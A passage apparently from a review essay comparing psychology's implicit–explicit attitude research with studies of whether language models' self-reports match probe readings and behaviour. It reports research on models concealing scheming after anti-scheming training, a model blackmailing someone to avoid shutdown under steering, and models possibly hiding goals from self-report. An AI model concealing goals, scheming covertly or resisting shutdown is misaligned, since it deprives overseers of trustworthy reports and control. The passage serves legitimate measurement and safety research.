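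Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, looked for editing of this kind. They asked Gemma 4 12B to rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud, and compared its ratings with probe readings taken at the same point in the prompt. The model rated the doctor's self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did. If it had been withholding unkind judgements, the probe readings for these motives should have been higher than its ratings, but the two did not differ reliably. The ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the probe readings. For duty, when the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the rating was 1.18 and the probe reading was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is the level of texts that state the motive outright. These results show that a model's answers can exceed what a probe detects, but because the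 model was judging someone else, they do not show that it misreports its own goals.

### When the probe or the question is at fault

If the measurement version is true of language models, the probe, the question or both are poor instruments. Wu and Shi tested their probes by writing the motive into the story. When the story said that the doctor wanted to harm the colleague, the probe for that motive rose to about 1, as it should. But when a sentence made the two doctors rivals for a job, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 and the self-interest probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The probe may miss self-interest that a story only implies, so its low reading is weak evidence that the model was withholding nothing.

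In Martorell and Bianchi's study, the problem seems to lie more with the question. They steered models along their probes and had a separate model judge which of two responses better expressed the intended mood. It was right 82% of the time in the median case, so the probes had picked up something relevant. But when they compared each rating with all four probes, the rating was most closely associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases. Chance would give 8, although the match was slightly better than chance on a finer test. In one Llama model, the happiness rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the happiness probe, which makes it a poor measure of happiness even if the model isn't hiding anything.

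If poor measurement causes the gap, it might close as models get better at answering. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* cites research in which more capable models' self-reported feelings agreed better with their choices. Martorell and Bianchi found no such improvement among models ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, but all of these are small by current standards.

### What would close the gap

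If the gap between the measures comes from editing, it should shrink when people no longer have a reason to edit. If it comes from measurement error, it should shrink when the instruments improve. Suppose an indirect and an explicit measure correlate at .50 in each of two groups. In the first group, nobody edits, but half the variance in each measure is random error. In the second, neither measure has random error, but people adjust their answers on the explicit measure by amounts unrelated to their attitudes, which makes the variance of those answers four times that of the attitudes.

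| | Correlation if error causes the gap | Correlation if editing causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One round of testing | .50 | .50 |
| Average of four rounds | .80 | .50 |
| No reason to edit | .50 | 1.00 |

Averaging reduces only random error, so if the tests are mismatched, researchers have to redesign them. If a gap remained after they had improved the instruments and removed every reason for people to edit their answers, it would count against the one-attitude view.

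Psychologists can try to remove people's reason to edit their answers by convincing them that a machine will detect lies. This is harder with a model that suspects it is being tested, or one whose answer comes from training rather than any motive. Agreement between a model's words and behaviour can also mislead. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about rules against covert action, such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in tests. OpenAI points out that the result would look the same if training had only taught the model to conceal its scheming better. In that case, its words and behaviour would agree because the model was editing both.

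### Which measure is nearer the truth

The main objection to the one-attitude view is that its defenders must justify treating one measure as closer to the truth. Fazio prefers indirect measures because, he argues, they don't rely on a direct report and so are meant to give a "more proximal estimate" of what is in memory. But this makes them closer to the attitude only if the attitude is the association that comes to mind automatically, which is how he defines it. Someone who thinks a person's attitude is what they endorse on reflection would say that Carla's attitude is +1 and that the indirect test picks up an old habit.

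Even on Fazio's definition, an indirect measure isn't always closer to the attitude. In a 2006 study, Han, Olson and Fazio taught people that one of two unfamiliar objects was clearly better, then showed them a video of two boys giving absurd opinions that contradicted this. The participants thought the boys were foolish, yet the video weakened the preference they showed on the standard IAT. It had no effect on a priming measure or a modified IAT. This supports Karpinski and Hilton's suggestion that the IAT may register associations people have been exposed to, rather than their own attitudes.

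Schimmack holds that researchers must assess the validity of each measure separately instead of ranking the measures in general. Schimmack's standard for validity is whatever the measures have in common. But if all the measures partly reflected familiarity with the same cultural stereotypes, what they have in common would include that familiarity as well as an attitude.

A probe may detect a goal that a language model represents but does not pursue, as with the stories about rebellious machines, even though it reads the model's activations before the model answers. When researchers have put a goal into a model themselves, they can check whether the probe or the self-report recovers it. They have no known answer to check against for goals that arise in ordinary training, so trusting the same measure there means assuming that the model represents both kinds of goal in the same way.

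## The view that two processes produce two answers

On the two-process view, a person can give two conflicting answers from a single store of memories. The first process brings associations to mind whether or not the person believes them. In the second, the person judges which of the resulting thoughts to accept.

The best-known version of this view is the associative-propositional evaluation (APE) model, which Gawronski and Bodenhausen first proposed in 2006 and describe in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (2018).

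### From a reaction to a judgement

Suppose Carla, whose automatic reaction to an ethnic group is –2, sees a photograph of one of its members. The photograph activates her concept of the group, and activation spreads to whatever she associates with it, including unpleasant things, which produces a mild negative reaction. At this stage, it doesn't matter what she thinks of these associations. Someone who has often seen Muslims and terrorism mentioned together in the news may think of terrorism on meeting a Muslim, even if they reject the connection.

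Carla's reaction then gives rise to a proposition, a statement that can be true or false. People accept such propositions by default, and reconsider them only if they conflict with other beliefs they have in mind at the time. Carla has two such beliefs, numbered 2 and 3 here:

1. I dislike this group.
2. This group is at a disadvantage in society.
3. It is wrong to dislike people who are at a disadvantage.

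Carla can't comfortably accept all three propositions. If she rejects the first as a basis for judging the group, she will give a favourable answer on a questionnaire while an indirect measure still shows her negative reaction. If she decides that the group isn't disadvantaged, or that there is nothing wrong with disliking it, she can keep the first proposition and the two measures will agree. She might also look for information that removes the conflict. Ben has the same reaction but no conflict, because he sees nothing wrong with it.

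The three propositions are compatible, because Carla could accept them all and conclude that she is at fault. They conflict only if she also believes that she is a fair person. So a researcher who doesn't know which beliefs Carla has in mind can't predict whether her two answers will differ.

Fazio's model also allows Carla to correct herself sincerely if she has the motivation and opportunity. The APE model is more specific about how she uses them. Under that model, her answer should not change if she thinks for longer but finds no conflict.

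Rejecting a thought doesn't switch off the associations behind it. In Gawronski and Bodenhausen's example, someone thinks "old people are bad drivers" and dismisses the idea as false. Their considered opinion of old people may improve, but the association remains, and dwelling on it may even strengthen it. If they instead affirm that old people are good drivers, they create or activate a favourable association, and both measures should improve. The APE model therefore predicts different patterns of change:

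| What happens | Indirect measure | Explicit measure |
|---|---|---|
| New associations form and the person accepts the reaction | Changes | Changes |
| New associations form and the person rejects the reaction | Changes | Stays the same |
| The person rejects a reaction they used to accept | Stays the same | Changes |
| The person affirms a new belief | Changes | Changes |

A theory that allows all these patterns is hard to refute after the fact. It makes risky predictions only when researchers know in advance what people will accept or reject. Gawronski and Bodenhausen acknowledge that one such prediction failed. When people learned immediately which statements about a stranger were false, both measures reflected the true statements, although the theory predicted that the indirect measure would reflect whichever kind was more frequent. The predicted gap between the measures appeared only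 when the correction came later.

### One store and two answers

Gawronski and Bodenhausen assume that people store everything in a single associative network with several levels, and they reject descriptions of their model as a theory of two kinds of memory. At a lower level, "aspirin" might have a direct link to "headache", while a higher level specifies that aspirin relieves headaches. The word "aspirin" could then produce a slightly negative reaction in someone who, when asked, says that aspirin is good.

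On the two-attitudes view, Anna has a stored evaluation of –2 from childhood and another of +3 from adulthood. On the APE model, she may have only the associations behind the –2, along with what she knows about her friends and believes about fairness, and she works out a favourable judgement from these when someone asks. If she stopped believing that the contempt she grew up with was unjust, the APE model predicts that her considered answer should fall at once, whereas a stored +3 could persist for a while. Hurrying her wouldn't distinguish the two views, because she might either fail to retrieve the newer evaluation or fail to check her first reaction.

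Like Fazio's model, the APE model does not easily explain a gap that lasts for decades, because years of affirming that members of the group are good people should have raised Anna's IAT score. A lasting gap makes more sense if she has mostly rejected her old reaction without affirming anything in its place, or if the old associations were very strong.

### Two systems that compete for control

In *Reflective and Impulsive Determinants of Social Behavior* (2004), Strack and Deutsch proposed the reflective-impulsive model, in which two systems with different operating principles control behaviour. The impulsive system links things that have occurred together or resemble each other. It is fast, needs little mental capacity and is always active. The reflective system combines concepts into statements, treats them as true or false, and weighs the value and likelihood of possible outcomes. It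 is slower, and distraction or very high or low arousal can disrupt it. When both are active, they work in parallel and may push behaviour in opposite directions.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people opened red and blue doors on a computer screen. One colour led to a very unpleasant photograph for 0.8 seconds and then, four seconds later, a very pleasant one for four seconds. With the other colour, the pleasant photograph came first and the unpleasant one lasted longer. When asked, people more often preferred the door with the longer pleasant photograph, but they found it harder to resist the impulse to open the other door, which led immediately to a pleasant one.

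Even this two-system model has only one lasting store, so it doesn't require a second stored evaluation. Strack and Deutsch compare the impulsive system to long-term memory and the reflective system to temporary storage, whose contents fade unless the person rehearses them. The reflective system takes its concepts from the impulsive one, and thinking about two things together can leave an association between them.

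### The view that automatic evaluations are propositions too

*Attitudes beyond associations* (De Houwer, Van Dessel and Moran, 2020) proposes that all evaluations, including automatic ones, depend on propositions, with no separate associative process. A proposition specifies how things are related and can be true or false, whereas a simple association between John and Mary leaves open whether John loves Mary, Mary loves John, or they merely work together. When the word "flowers" appears briefly before "happy" in a priming test, a person may automatically retrieve the proposition "flowers are good", which makes it easier to classify "happy" as good.

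De Houwer (2018), in *Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning*, explains that people usually need time, effort and awareness to form a proposition, but may later retrieve it automatically, even if they no longer believe it. On this account, a person's quick and considered answers can differ because the conditions of the two tests lead them to retrieve different propositions or give them different opportunities to reason from those propositions.

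Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, argues for a similar conclusion by considering how associations change. Someone who associates ten o'clock with beer will keep thinking of beer at ten, however good the reasons they hear for not doing so. Weakening the association would take new experiences, such as many evenings without beer. Mandelbaum thinks that arguments do change people's implicit biases, and that these biases therefore can't consist of associations. The paper concludes that they come from unconscious beliefs.

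Gawronski and Bodenhausen can reply that, in their model, an argument can change an automatic evaluation if the person affirms its conclusion. Showing that propositions sometimes affect automatic evaluations also doesn't show that they are responsible for all of them. Mandelbaum's argument is stronger against a theory in which automatic evaluations change only through repeated experience.

In Mandelbaum's account, the number of processes is also separate from the number of stored evaluations. A person could unconsciously believe that a group is dangerous and consciously believe that it is not. Both attitudes would be beliefs, but the person would still have two conflicting evaluations in memory, much as in the two-attitudes view.

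Some of the dispute is about words. De Houwer counts an associative network as propositional if it can represent relations with a truth value. In *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose*, a comment on the 2006 paper, Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch instead describe propositions as associations whose order matters. But it is still an empirical question whether people who encounter two things together form a link that ignores how the things are related.

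Moran and Bar-Anan tested this in 2013 with unfamiliar cartoon creatures that started or stopped pleasant or unpleasant sounds. Participants said they preferred creatures that stopped unpleasant sounds to those that stopped pleasant ones. On an IAT, they favoured creatures that had appeared with pleasant sounds, whether the creatures had started or stopped the sounds. The APE model attributes the second result to a direct link between creature and sound. De Houwer and colleagues reply that people could have stored two propositions, "it appeared with a scream" and "it ended the scream", and retrieved a different one in each test. They accept that experiments can't decide between the broad approaches, because some version of each can explain almost any result.

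### What would correspond in a language model

The two-process view applies to a language model only if the model forms a quick evaluation, whether or not it fits the model's other commitments, and can reject that evaluation in a later step. For example, a model trained on many stories about machines that resist being switched off might first represent being switched off as bad, then reject that evaluation because it conflicts with the principle that developers should be able to correct their models, and finally answer that it doesn't mind. A single set of learned associations and principles could produce both evaluations, without a second stored goal.

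One possible counterpart is the difference between answering immediately and answering after written reasoning, often called a chain of thought. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) compares settings without such reasoning to System 1, a common name for fast, intuitive thinking, and high-reasoning settings to System 2, which is slower and deliberate. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) likewise compares models without built-in reasoning to System 1 and models with it to System 2.

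*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers a version closer to the APE model. It represents intuition as an immediate answer or a short chain of thought, and deliberation as a long one. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Working through the steps gives 5 cents. The theory treats deliberation as a learned habit that doesn't require a separate system.

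*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning reduced bias scores by up to 91% in some settings. Researchers can also edit the reasoning. For example, they could remove the principle about correcting models and see whether the answer about being switched off changes. They can't test Carla's beliefs about fairness as directly.

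A model's immediate answer isn't clearly automatic in the human sense. Psychologists call an evaluation automatic if, for example, it still occurs when people have little time or are busy with something else. A model uses every layer to produce an immediate answer, and post-training may already have made that answer tactful. When the model writes out its reasoning, it repeats the same kind of computation for each new token, with the text it has written so far as additional input, rather than switching to a different mechanism.

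*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* points out that a model uses the same parameters, its learned numerical settings, for direct and indirect tests. The paper leaves open whether reasoning adds something more deliberative. Shared parameters don't rule out two processes. Strack and Deutsch accept that a single neural network ultimately implements both of their systems, and they distinguish the systems by what they compute.

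Engineers have also tried building the two systems as separate modules. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined a design in which one module predicts tokens and another helps it reason, with the two exchanging lists of numbers. A single network allowed the same number of intermediate steps performed nearly as well as the two-module design, and sometimes equally well. This result concerns reasoning performance and doesn't show how a model evaluates things, but it gives little reason to expect that deliberation needs a separate module.

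Written reasoning also doesn't always work as a check, because a model might write a justification for an answer that was already likely. *To Think or Not To Think* found that a model without built-in reasoning could outperform reasoning models on questions about other people's mental states when given a simple prompt to work step by step. It also notes that current systems usually stay in one mode for a whole question. In the APE model, by contrast, a conflict between beliefs prompts a person to reconsider.

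The other possible counterpart is the difference between a probe reading from a middle layer and the model's final output. A middle layer might represent being switched off as bad before later layers override that evaluation. However, a middle layer is normally a stage in computing the answer, whereas Strack and Deutsch's impulsive system can control behaviour without the reflective one. If the probe detected only what machines in stories want, the model would have no evaluation of its own for later layers to override.

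One proposal treats a model's immediate answer as the quick response and compares it with an answer given after written reasoning, while the other treats it as the considered response and compares it with a reading from the model's middle layers. If researchers find a gap in both comparisons, they can't assume that the two gaps have the same cause.

Researchers could test both proposals with a version of the aspirin example, by training a model on text in which an invented medicine repeatedly appears beside a disease that it prevents. If the probe or the immediate answer showed a negative evaluation of the medicine while the reasoned answer showed a positive one, the result would resemble the dissociation that the APE model predicts in people. If all three showed a positive evaluation, there would be no evidence that the model had learned to associate the medicine with the disease regardless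 of how the two are related.

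## How much of the gap comes from noise and mismatched tests

All three views are possible explanations for why two measures of the same thing disagree. Before choosing between them, it helps to know how much the measures would still disagree if they had no random error and involved comparable judgements.

### Random error

A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error. It limits how strongly the measure can correlate with anything else:

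observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose an indirect test has a reliability of .50, a questionnaire has a reliability of .80, and the two correlate at .20. To correct for unreliability, we divide .20 by the square root of .50 × .80, which is about .63. The estimated true correlation is then about .32, which raises the shared variance from 4% to 10%.

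If both measures reflected the same attitude and differed only through random error, they would correlate at .63. Error of this size can't reduce perfect agreement to a correlation of .20. That would require the two reliabilities to multiply to .04, for example if each were .20.

The correction depends on how researchers estimate reliability. They can check whether different parts of a test agree within one sitting, or they can retest people later and correlate the two scores. For the IAT, consistency within a sitting is usually around .8, while the retest correlation averages roughly .5. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) describe implicit measures in general as often adequately reliable on one occasion but unstable between occasions. Psychologists at first assumed that these measures picked up durable associations in memory.

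On those figures, about half the variation in IAT scores reflects lasting differences between people. Another 30% reflects differences that are real on the day but gone by the next test, and 20% is random error. For a psychologist studying lasting attitudes, the 30% counts as error, and .50 is the right reliability to use. But if people take both tests on the same afternoon, something in that day's news might affect both scores. It would then be fairer to count the 30% as real variation and use .80 for the IAT, which lowers the estimated true correlation from .32 to .25.

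Correcting for random error makes only a modest difference, and the average correlation of .24 in Hofmann and colleagues' meta-analysis already includes such a correction. In *Implicit attitude measures* (2001), whose data Schimmack reanalysed, Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji tested people four times at two-week intervals. Repeated testing makes it possible to estimate random error and remove it statistically. But this analysis can't remove a systematic difference between two tests, because that difference is the same every time.

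### Matching the two tests

The race IAT has people sort photographs of faces. The Modern Racism Scale asks how far they agree with claims such as that the government and the media show Black people more respect than they deserve. The first test is indirect and the second explicit, but the IAT also uses pictures of individuals and a simple sorting task, while the scale uses sentences about a whole group and asks for political opinions. Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, call the similarity between tests in such features structural fit, and tested how much it matters.

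They used the Affect Misattribution Procedure because it produces ratings, which, unlike response times, can be put on the same scale as opinions. In their first study, 75 students saw a Black or White face and then a Chinese character, each for a tenth of a second. The students were warned not to let the face influence them, then rated the character on a four-point scale from very unpleasant to very pleasant. In a direct version, they saw the same kind of sequence and used the same scale, but rated the face and ignored the character. The two versions therefore differed mainly in what the students were trying to rate. The students also completed two questionnaires, the Modern Racism Scale and Attitudes Toward Blacks.

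| | Direct rating of faces | Attitudes Toward Blacks | Modern Racism Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect rating of faces | .64 | .25 | .24 |
| Direct rating of faces | | .25 | .26 |
| Attitudes Toward Blacks | | | .68 |

The indirect test agreed far better with the direct ratings, which were the matched explicit test, than with the questionnaires. The direct ratings correlated with the questionnaires at only about .25, although all three measures were explicit. If a correlation of .25 between the indirect test and a questionnaire were enough to show that people have two attitudes, we would also have to conclude that they have one explicit attitude for faces and another for policies.

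In a second study, 48 students did the task with faces and with group labels such as "African Americans". Payne and colleagues ranked the explicit tests in advance by their similarity to each indirect test. The implicit–explicit correlations ranged from .21, for faces and the Modern Racism Scale, to .65, for direct and indirect ratings of the labels. More similar tests tended to correlate more strongly, with a rank correlation of .90 between similarity and correlation size. That figure is based on ten correlations from the same 48 people, so it is less certain than it looks.

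Scores on matched tests might also correlate because each person responds to this sort of task in their own way, whatever their attitudes. To check this, the researchers ran a third study with 66 students that added photographs of beer and water. Direct and indirect scores correlated at .44 for race and .41 for drinks, but scores for race did not correlate reliably with scores for drinks, even when the method was the same.

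A fourth study, with 71 students, kept the matched tests and varied the instructions. Some students read that every opinion was valid and that they should answer honestly even if their views weren't "politically correct". Others read that they should watch for bias in themselves. The correlation between the two tests was .71 in the first group and .31 in the second, so matching had not made the tests interchangeable. Because both groups took the same tests, mismatch can't explain the difference between the groups.

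The matched tests correlated at .53 on average. For the first three studies, the reported reliabilities allow a further correction for random error:

| Matched pair | Observed correlation | Reliabilities (indirect, direct) | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, first study | .64 | .69, .71 | .91 |
| Faces, second study | .48 | .71, .74 | .66 |
| Group labels, second study | .65 | .84, .80 | .79 |
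| Faces, third study | .44 | .75, .78 | .58 |
| Beer and water, third study | .41 | .90, .95 | .44 |

The samples were small, so the differences between the rows may not mean much. Still, every corrected figure for race is well above .34, the figure the same correction gives for the indirect test and Attitudes Toward Blacks in the first study. The tests for beer and water contained very little random error, yet more than half the gap remained. Editing may explain some of what remained. In earlier research with the same method, the two measures of attitudes to alcohol agreed better when people felt encouraged to report honestly.

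A supporter of the two-process view could object that matching the tests removed part of what the explicit test is meant to measure. In the direct version, people gave a "gut reaction" to a face shown for a tenth of a second, which does little to encourage reflection. The fourth study partly answers this objection, since people could evidently still adjust their direct ratings under social pressure. But toning down a rating takes less thought than working out what one believes about a group. Payne and colleagues accept that some researchers who are interested in deliberation will want to keep such differences between tests. The results show that intended and unintended quick reactions agree fairly well, but they are weaker evidence about how well either agrees with a person's considered opinion.

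### What models say and what they do

Mismatched tests are an obvious possible explanation for the gap in language models too. Han and colleagues had found that models' answers to personality questionnaires didn't predict their choices, but broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people as well, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models two kinds of question. Some came from the Big Five, a standard personality inventory, such as whether the model saw itself as cautious. Others were based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intention to do a specific thing predicts whether they do it. One of these asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular card game.

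The models then did four tasks. They played the card game, which measures risk-taking, and took a version of the IAT. They also took a sycophancy test based on Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity to a majority. In an honesty test, they stated their confidence in an answer and later had a chance to revise it. Each model went through about 54 runs with different settings and system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), and the researchers correlated answers with behaviour across each model's runs.

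When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour on the three tasks other than the IAT, about as high as the correlation between intentions and behaviour in people. For the Big Five questions, the correlation was at most .07 on any of the three. The researchers then moved the task to a separate conversation, where the model could not see its earlier answers. In the table, "consistency" is the correlation between a measure's scores in the two arrangements.

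| Task | Agreement in one conversation | Agreement in separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | –.07 | .59 | –.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | –.59 | –.66 | .52 | .98 |

Agreement on sycophancy disappeared. The models' statements were still fairly consistent, but their behaviour after the questions was unrelated to their behaviour without them. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that asking a model to evaluate a policy tends to make the model adopt it. So specific questions can uncover agreement that broad ones miss, but they can also create agreement if they are asked just before the task.

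The attenuation formula can estimate how much of the gap instability might explain. For honesty, it divides the observed correlation of .53 by .60, the square root of .81 × .45. The corrected correlation is .88, which would leave only a small gap. This is only a rough estimate, because the consistency figures come from two different arrangements and average over models. The correction is impossible for sycophancy, because that measure has no consistency and so captures no stable tendency for a self-report to match.

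In the work on implicit bias, a model tended to sort in a more stereotyped way in runs where it declared a stronger intention to sort without bias, whether or not it could see its declaration. Random error can't explain this result either, because it pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse its sign. Kocielnik and colleagues suspect that training shaped both the declaration and the bias.

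The models also varied widely around these averages. Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept correlations of about .65 across separate conversations, while Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to –.14. Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier, but it did not bring the self-reports of any of the other nine models into agreement with their behaviour.

### A questionnaire written for models

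Questionnaires written for humans, even specific ones, may also cover the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers to the direct questions formed five groups, which Contreras called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of those replies for the same five qualities.

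The self-reports correlated at .965 or higher between runs, so they contained much less random error than IAT scores do. The human ratings were less reliable, at .31 to .62. The last column allows for error in both measures.

| Quality | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | After correction for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | –.10 | –.18 |
| Guardedness | –.14 | –.18 |
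| Boldness | .10 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 |

With only 25 models, each estimate is imprecise. The uncertainty range for verbosity, for example, runs from –.18 to .70 before correction. The average of .09 is more precise, with an upper limit of .18. Noise is least likely to explain the result for guardedness, because the human ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as close to average, but people rated it much more guarded.

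The correction does not account for mismatched tests, however. Contreras wrote some questions as statements to agree or disagree with, and others as short scenarios with four possible responses. The two formats were supposed to cover the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other, with an average correlation of –.07. Both formats are explicit measures, and they failed to agree, as did the face ratings and questionnaires in Payne and colleagues' first study. A model's answer on a rating scale may poorly predict its answers to almost anything else, including other questions about itself.

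Two measures may also agree because they share a bias. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models, but at only .18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely statistically significant. If it holds up, a developer who checked self-reports only against AI judges would think them much more accurate than one who checked them against human raters.

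### A question that changes the state

Contreras and Kocielnik and colleagues compared self-reports with behaviour. Martorell and Bianchi compared self-reports with their probes for happiness and three other states. Each of their eight models had 100 conversations with another model that played the user. They varied the topics, from vegetarian cooking to another rejected job application, to produce a range of moods.

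Part of the gap is random error, which Martorell and Bianchi reduced by averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. The averaged happiness rating had a rank correlation of .44 with the probe after the question, compared with .31 for a single sampled digit.

Averaging didn't make the rating track the state before the question. Ratings of interest and focus, like those of happiness, rose over the ten turns while the probe readings fell. Both rose only for impulsivity. Probe readings taken before the question also explained only 2.0% of the variance in the rating, compared with 13.6% for readings taken after it.

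The two readings differ in timing, and the first averages over a whole response while the second comes from a single token. Using a single token doesn't explain the stronger link, because in the copy of the conversation without the question, the single-token reading at the start of the model's next message had almost no association with the rating.

The question also moved the probe by about three standard deviations, but a shift of the same size in every conversation would not reduce a correlation. For example, if the happiness probe reads 1, 2 and 3 in three conversations and a question adds 3 to each, the new readings of 4, 5 and 6 correlate perfectly with the old ones. If the new readings are 5, 4 and 6 instead, the correlation is only .50. Martorell and Bianchi found an uneven shift like this. Probe readings at the start of consecutive messages normally correlated at about .50, but the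 correlation fell to .12 when a rating question came between them.

The same direction in the activations has one value before the question and another after it. This change isn't random error, because the same question in the same conversation would produce the same readings again, and averaging repeated runs wouldn't recover the original order. It also doesn't show a second happiness state, which would have to exist alongside the first. The rating can be a reasonable report of the later value and still be wrong about the earlier one. Martorell and Bianchi point out that human self-reports have the same weakness, because reporting an emotion can change it.

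The question about the length of the previous response moved the probes just as far, but probe readings taken after it barely predicted the happiness rating. The rating tracked only the readings taken after the happiness question itself, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by asking something neutral first.

Steering a model along a probe's direction changed its rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 9, which suggests that the ratings depend on the probed states. The evidence is weaker for the two smallest Llama models, where the probe's effect exceeded that of all 20 random directions in only four of eight cases.

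Even after the question, each rating usually followed the probe for another state more closely than the probe for its own. The four ratings tended to rise and fall together from turn to turn, but the four probes did not, so the ratings seem to share an influence that the probed states don't, possibly the general tone of the conversation. A model's rating of its own state was associated with its rating of the user's state almost as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant", which presumably means itself.

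### Probes and self-reports in Anthropic's system cards

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic made a similar comparison with a much more capable model. An automated interviewer covered 41 aspects of the model's circumstances, such as its ability to end conversations, in around 40 interviews each. Where a question touched on something potentially negative, the model rated its overall sentiment from 1 to 7. Anthropic correlated these ratings with 57 emotion probes. The strongest correlations were between .3 and .4 in size, including .40 for "refreshed" and –.37 for "exasperated".

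A correlation of .40 corresponds to 16% of the variance, close to the 13.6% that Martorell and Bianchi found after their question. Anthropic also read the probes on the turn when the model gave its rating, so the result doesn't show whether the rating matched the model's state before the interviewer asked for it. The quoted figures are the highest of 57, so the typical probe must have agreed less well with the ratings.

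The way questions were asked affected both measures. Probe readings became more positive when a question opened with a statement that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The model's self-ratings differed by 0.85 points between interviewers who led it in a positive direction and those who led it in a negative one. Anthropic examined the interviews where probes and ratings disagreed most and found no clear sign that the model was suppressing an internal state, but said it would need to better understand the relationship between the two measures to be confident.

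### What the probes may be misreading

A probe that separates happy text from sad text may not measure the model's own happiness. Martorell and Bianchi cite research at Anthropic in which emotion probes responded to the emotions of any character in the text. In a conversation about a rejected job application, such a probe could be responding to the user's disappointment. Anthropic also warns that its probes respond to surface wording and context.

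A probe might also be detecting a kind of situation rather than an emotion. People describe failure, danger and loss in emotional language, so a direction that represents "things are going badly" would closely resemble one that represents sadness. It would be hard to tell them apart by steering, because a model pushed towards "things are going badly" would probably write sadder text too. In separate research on emotion concepts, Anthropic found that steering a model towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that "desperation" is the right name for it.

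After a rating question, a probe may respond to the form of the request as well as to the digit the model is about to give. The large shift after the question about length suggests this. If so, some of the shift would be a change in the probe's reading without any change in mood. Martorell and Bianchi's steering tests showed that their probes pick up something relevant, but the probes may be less accurate on long conversations because they were built from short answers.

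### How much measurement explains

For racial attitudes, measurement problems explain a large part of the gap between implicit and explicit measures. In Payne and colleagues' first study, the typical correlation between mismatched tests was .25. Matching the tests and correcting for random error raised it to .91, almost nine-tenths of the way from .25 to a perfect correlation. The lowest comparable figure for race, .58 in the third study, is still more than two-fifths of the way. Most of the increase in the first study came from matching, since correcting for random error alone left the correlation below .35. These figures probably overstate the role of measurement problems, because the matched tests also gave people little reason to reflect. Measurement problems also don't explain why the correlation fell from .71 to .31 when people were told to watch for bias.

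Random error explains less of the gap in language models. Models repeat their questionnaire answers almost perfectly, and correcting for the unreliability of human ratings left four of Contreras's five correlations between –.18 and .26. The choice of question matters more, as the contrast between the Big Five and the specific questions shows, but some of the agreement found with specific questions depends on the model seeing its own answers.

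Nobody can yet estimate how much of the gap between probes and self-reports comes from mismatched tests, as Payne and colleagues could for implicit and explicit attitude measures. In a comparable experiment, a model would rate an ambiguous sentence that follows a mention of being switched off, with an instruction to ignore the mention. It would separately rate being switched off on the same scale. Researchers could read the same probe at the same position in both versions. In the best available comparisons, any one probe leaves about 85% of the variation in models' ratings unexplained. Without such a test, nobody knows how much of that comes from the probes, the questions and the effect of asking.

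## Whether the report is edited before it is given

Better instruments close only part of the gap between implicit and explicit measures. If editing explains the rest, as Fazio's MODE model suggests, the measures should differ most on topics where people have the strongest reason to adjust their answers, and the gap should shrink when that reason disappears.

### Topics with more and less to hide

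Nosek (2005), in *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, tested the first prediction across 57 topics. Nearly 7,000 visitors to a website took an IAT on a pair such as tea and coffee and rated how warmly they felt towards each. Some further questions measured concern about self-presentation, such as whether the person tries to hide negative thoughts to avoid disapproval. Others measured how strong the preference was, whether liking one side meant disliking the other, and how distinctive the person thought their view was.

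The measures agreed less when people were more concerned about self-presentation, but the effect was small. When all four features were analyzed together, the effect size (d, where psychologists usually call .2 small) was .17 for self-presentation, .15 for strength of feeling, .24 for seeing the two sides as opposites and .18 for distinctiveness. When self-presentation was analyzed alone, its effect was only .06. People worry more about how they come across on topics they feel strongly about, and strong feelings make the measures agree more, which partly offsets the effect of self-presentation. Together, the four features accounted for about two-thirds of the differences between topics in how well the measures agreed.

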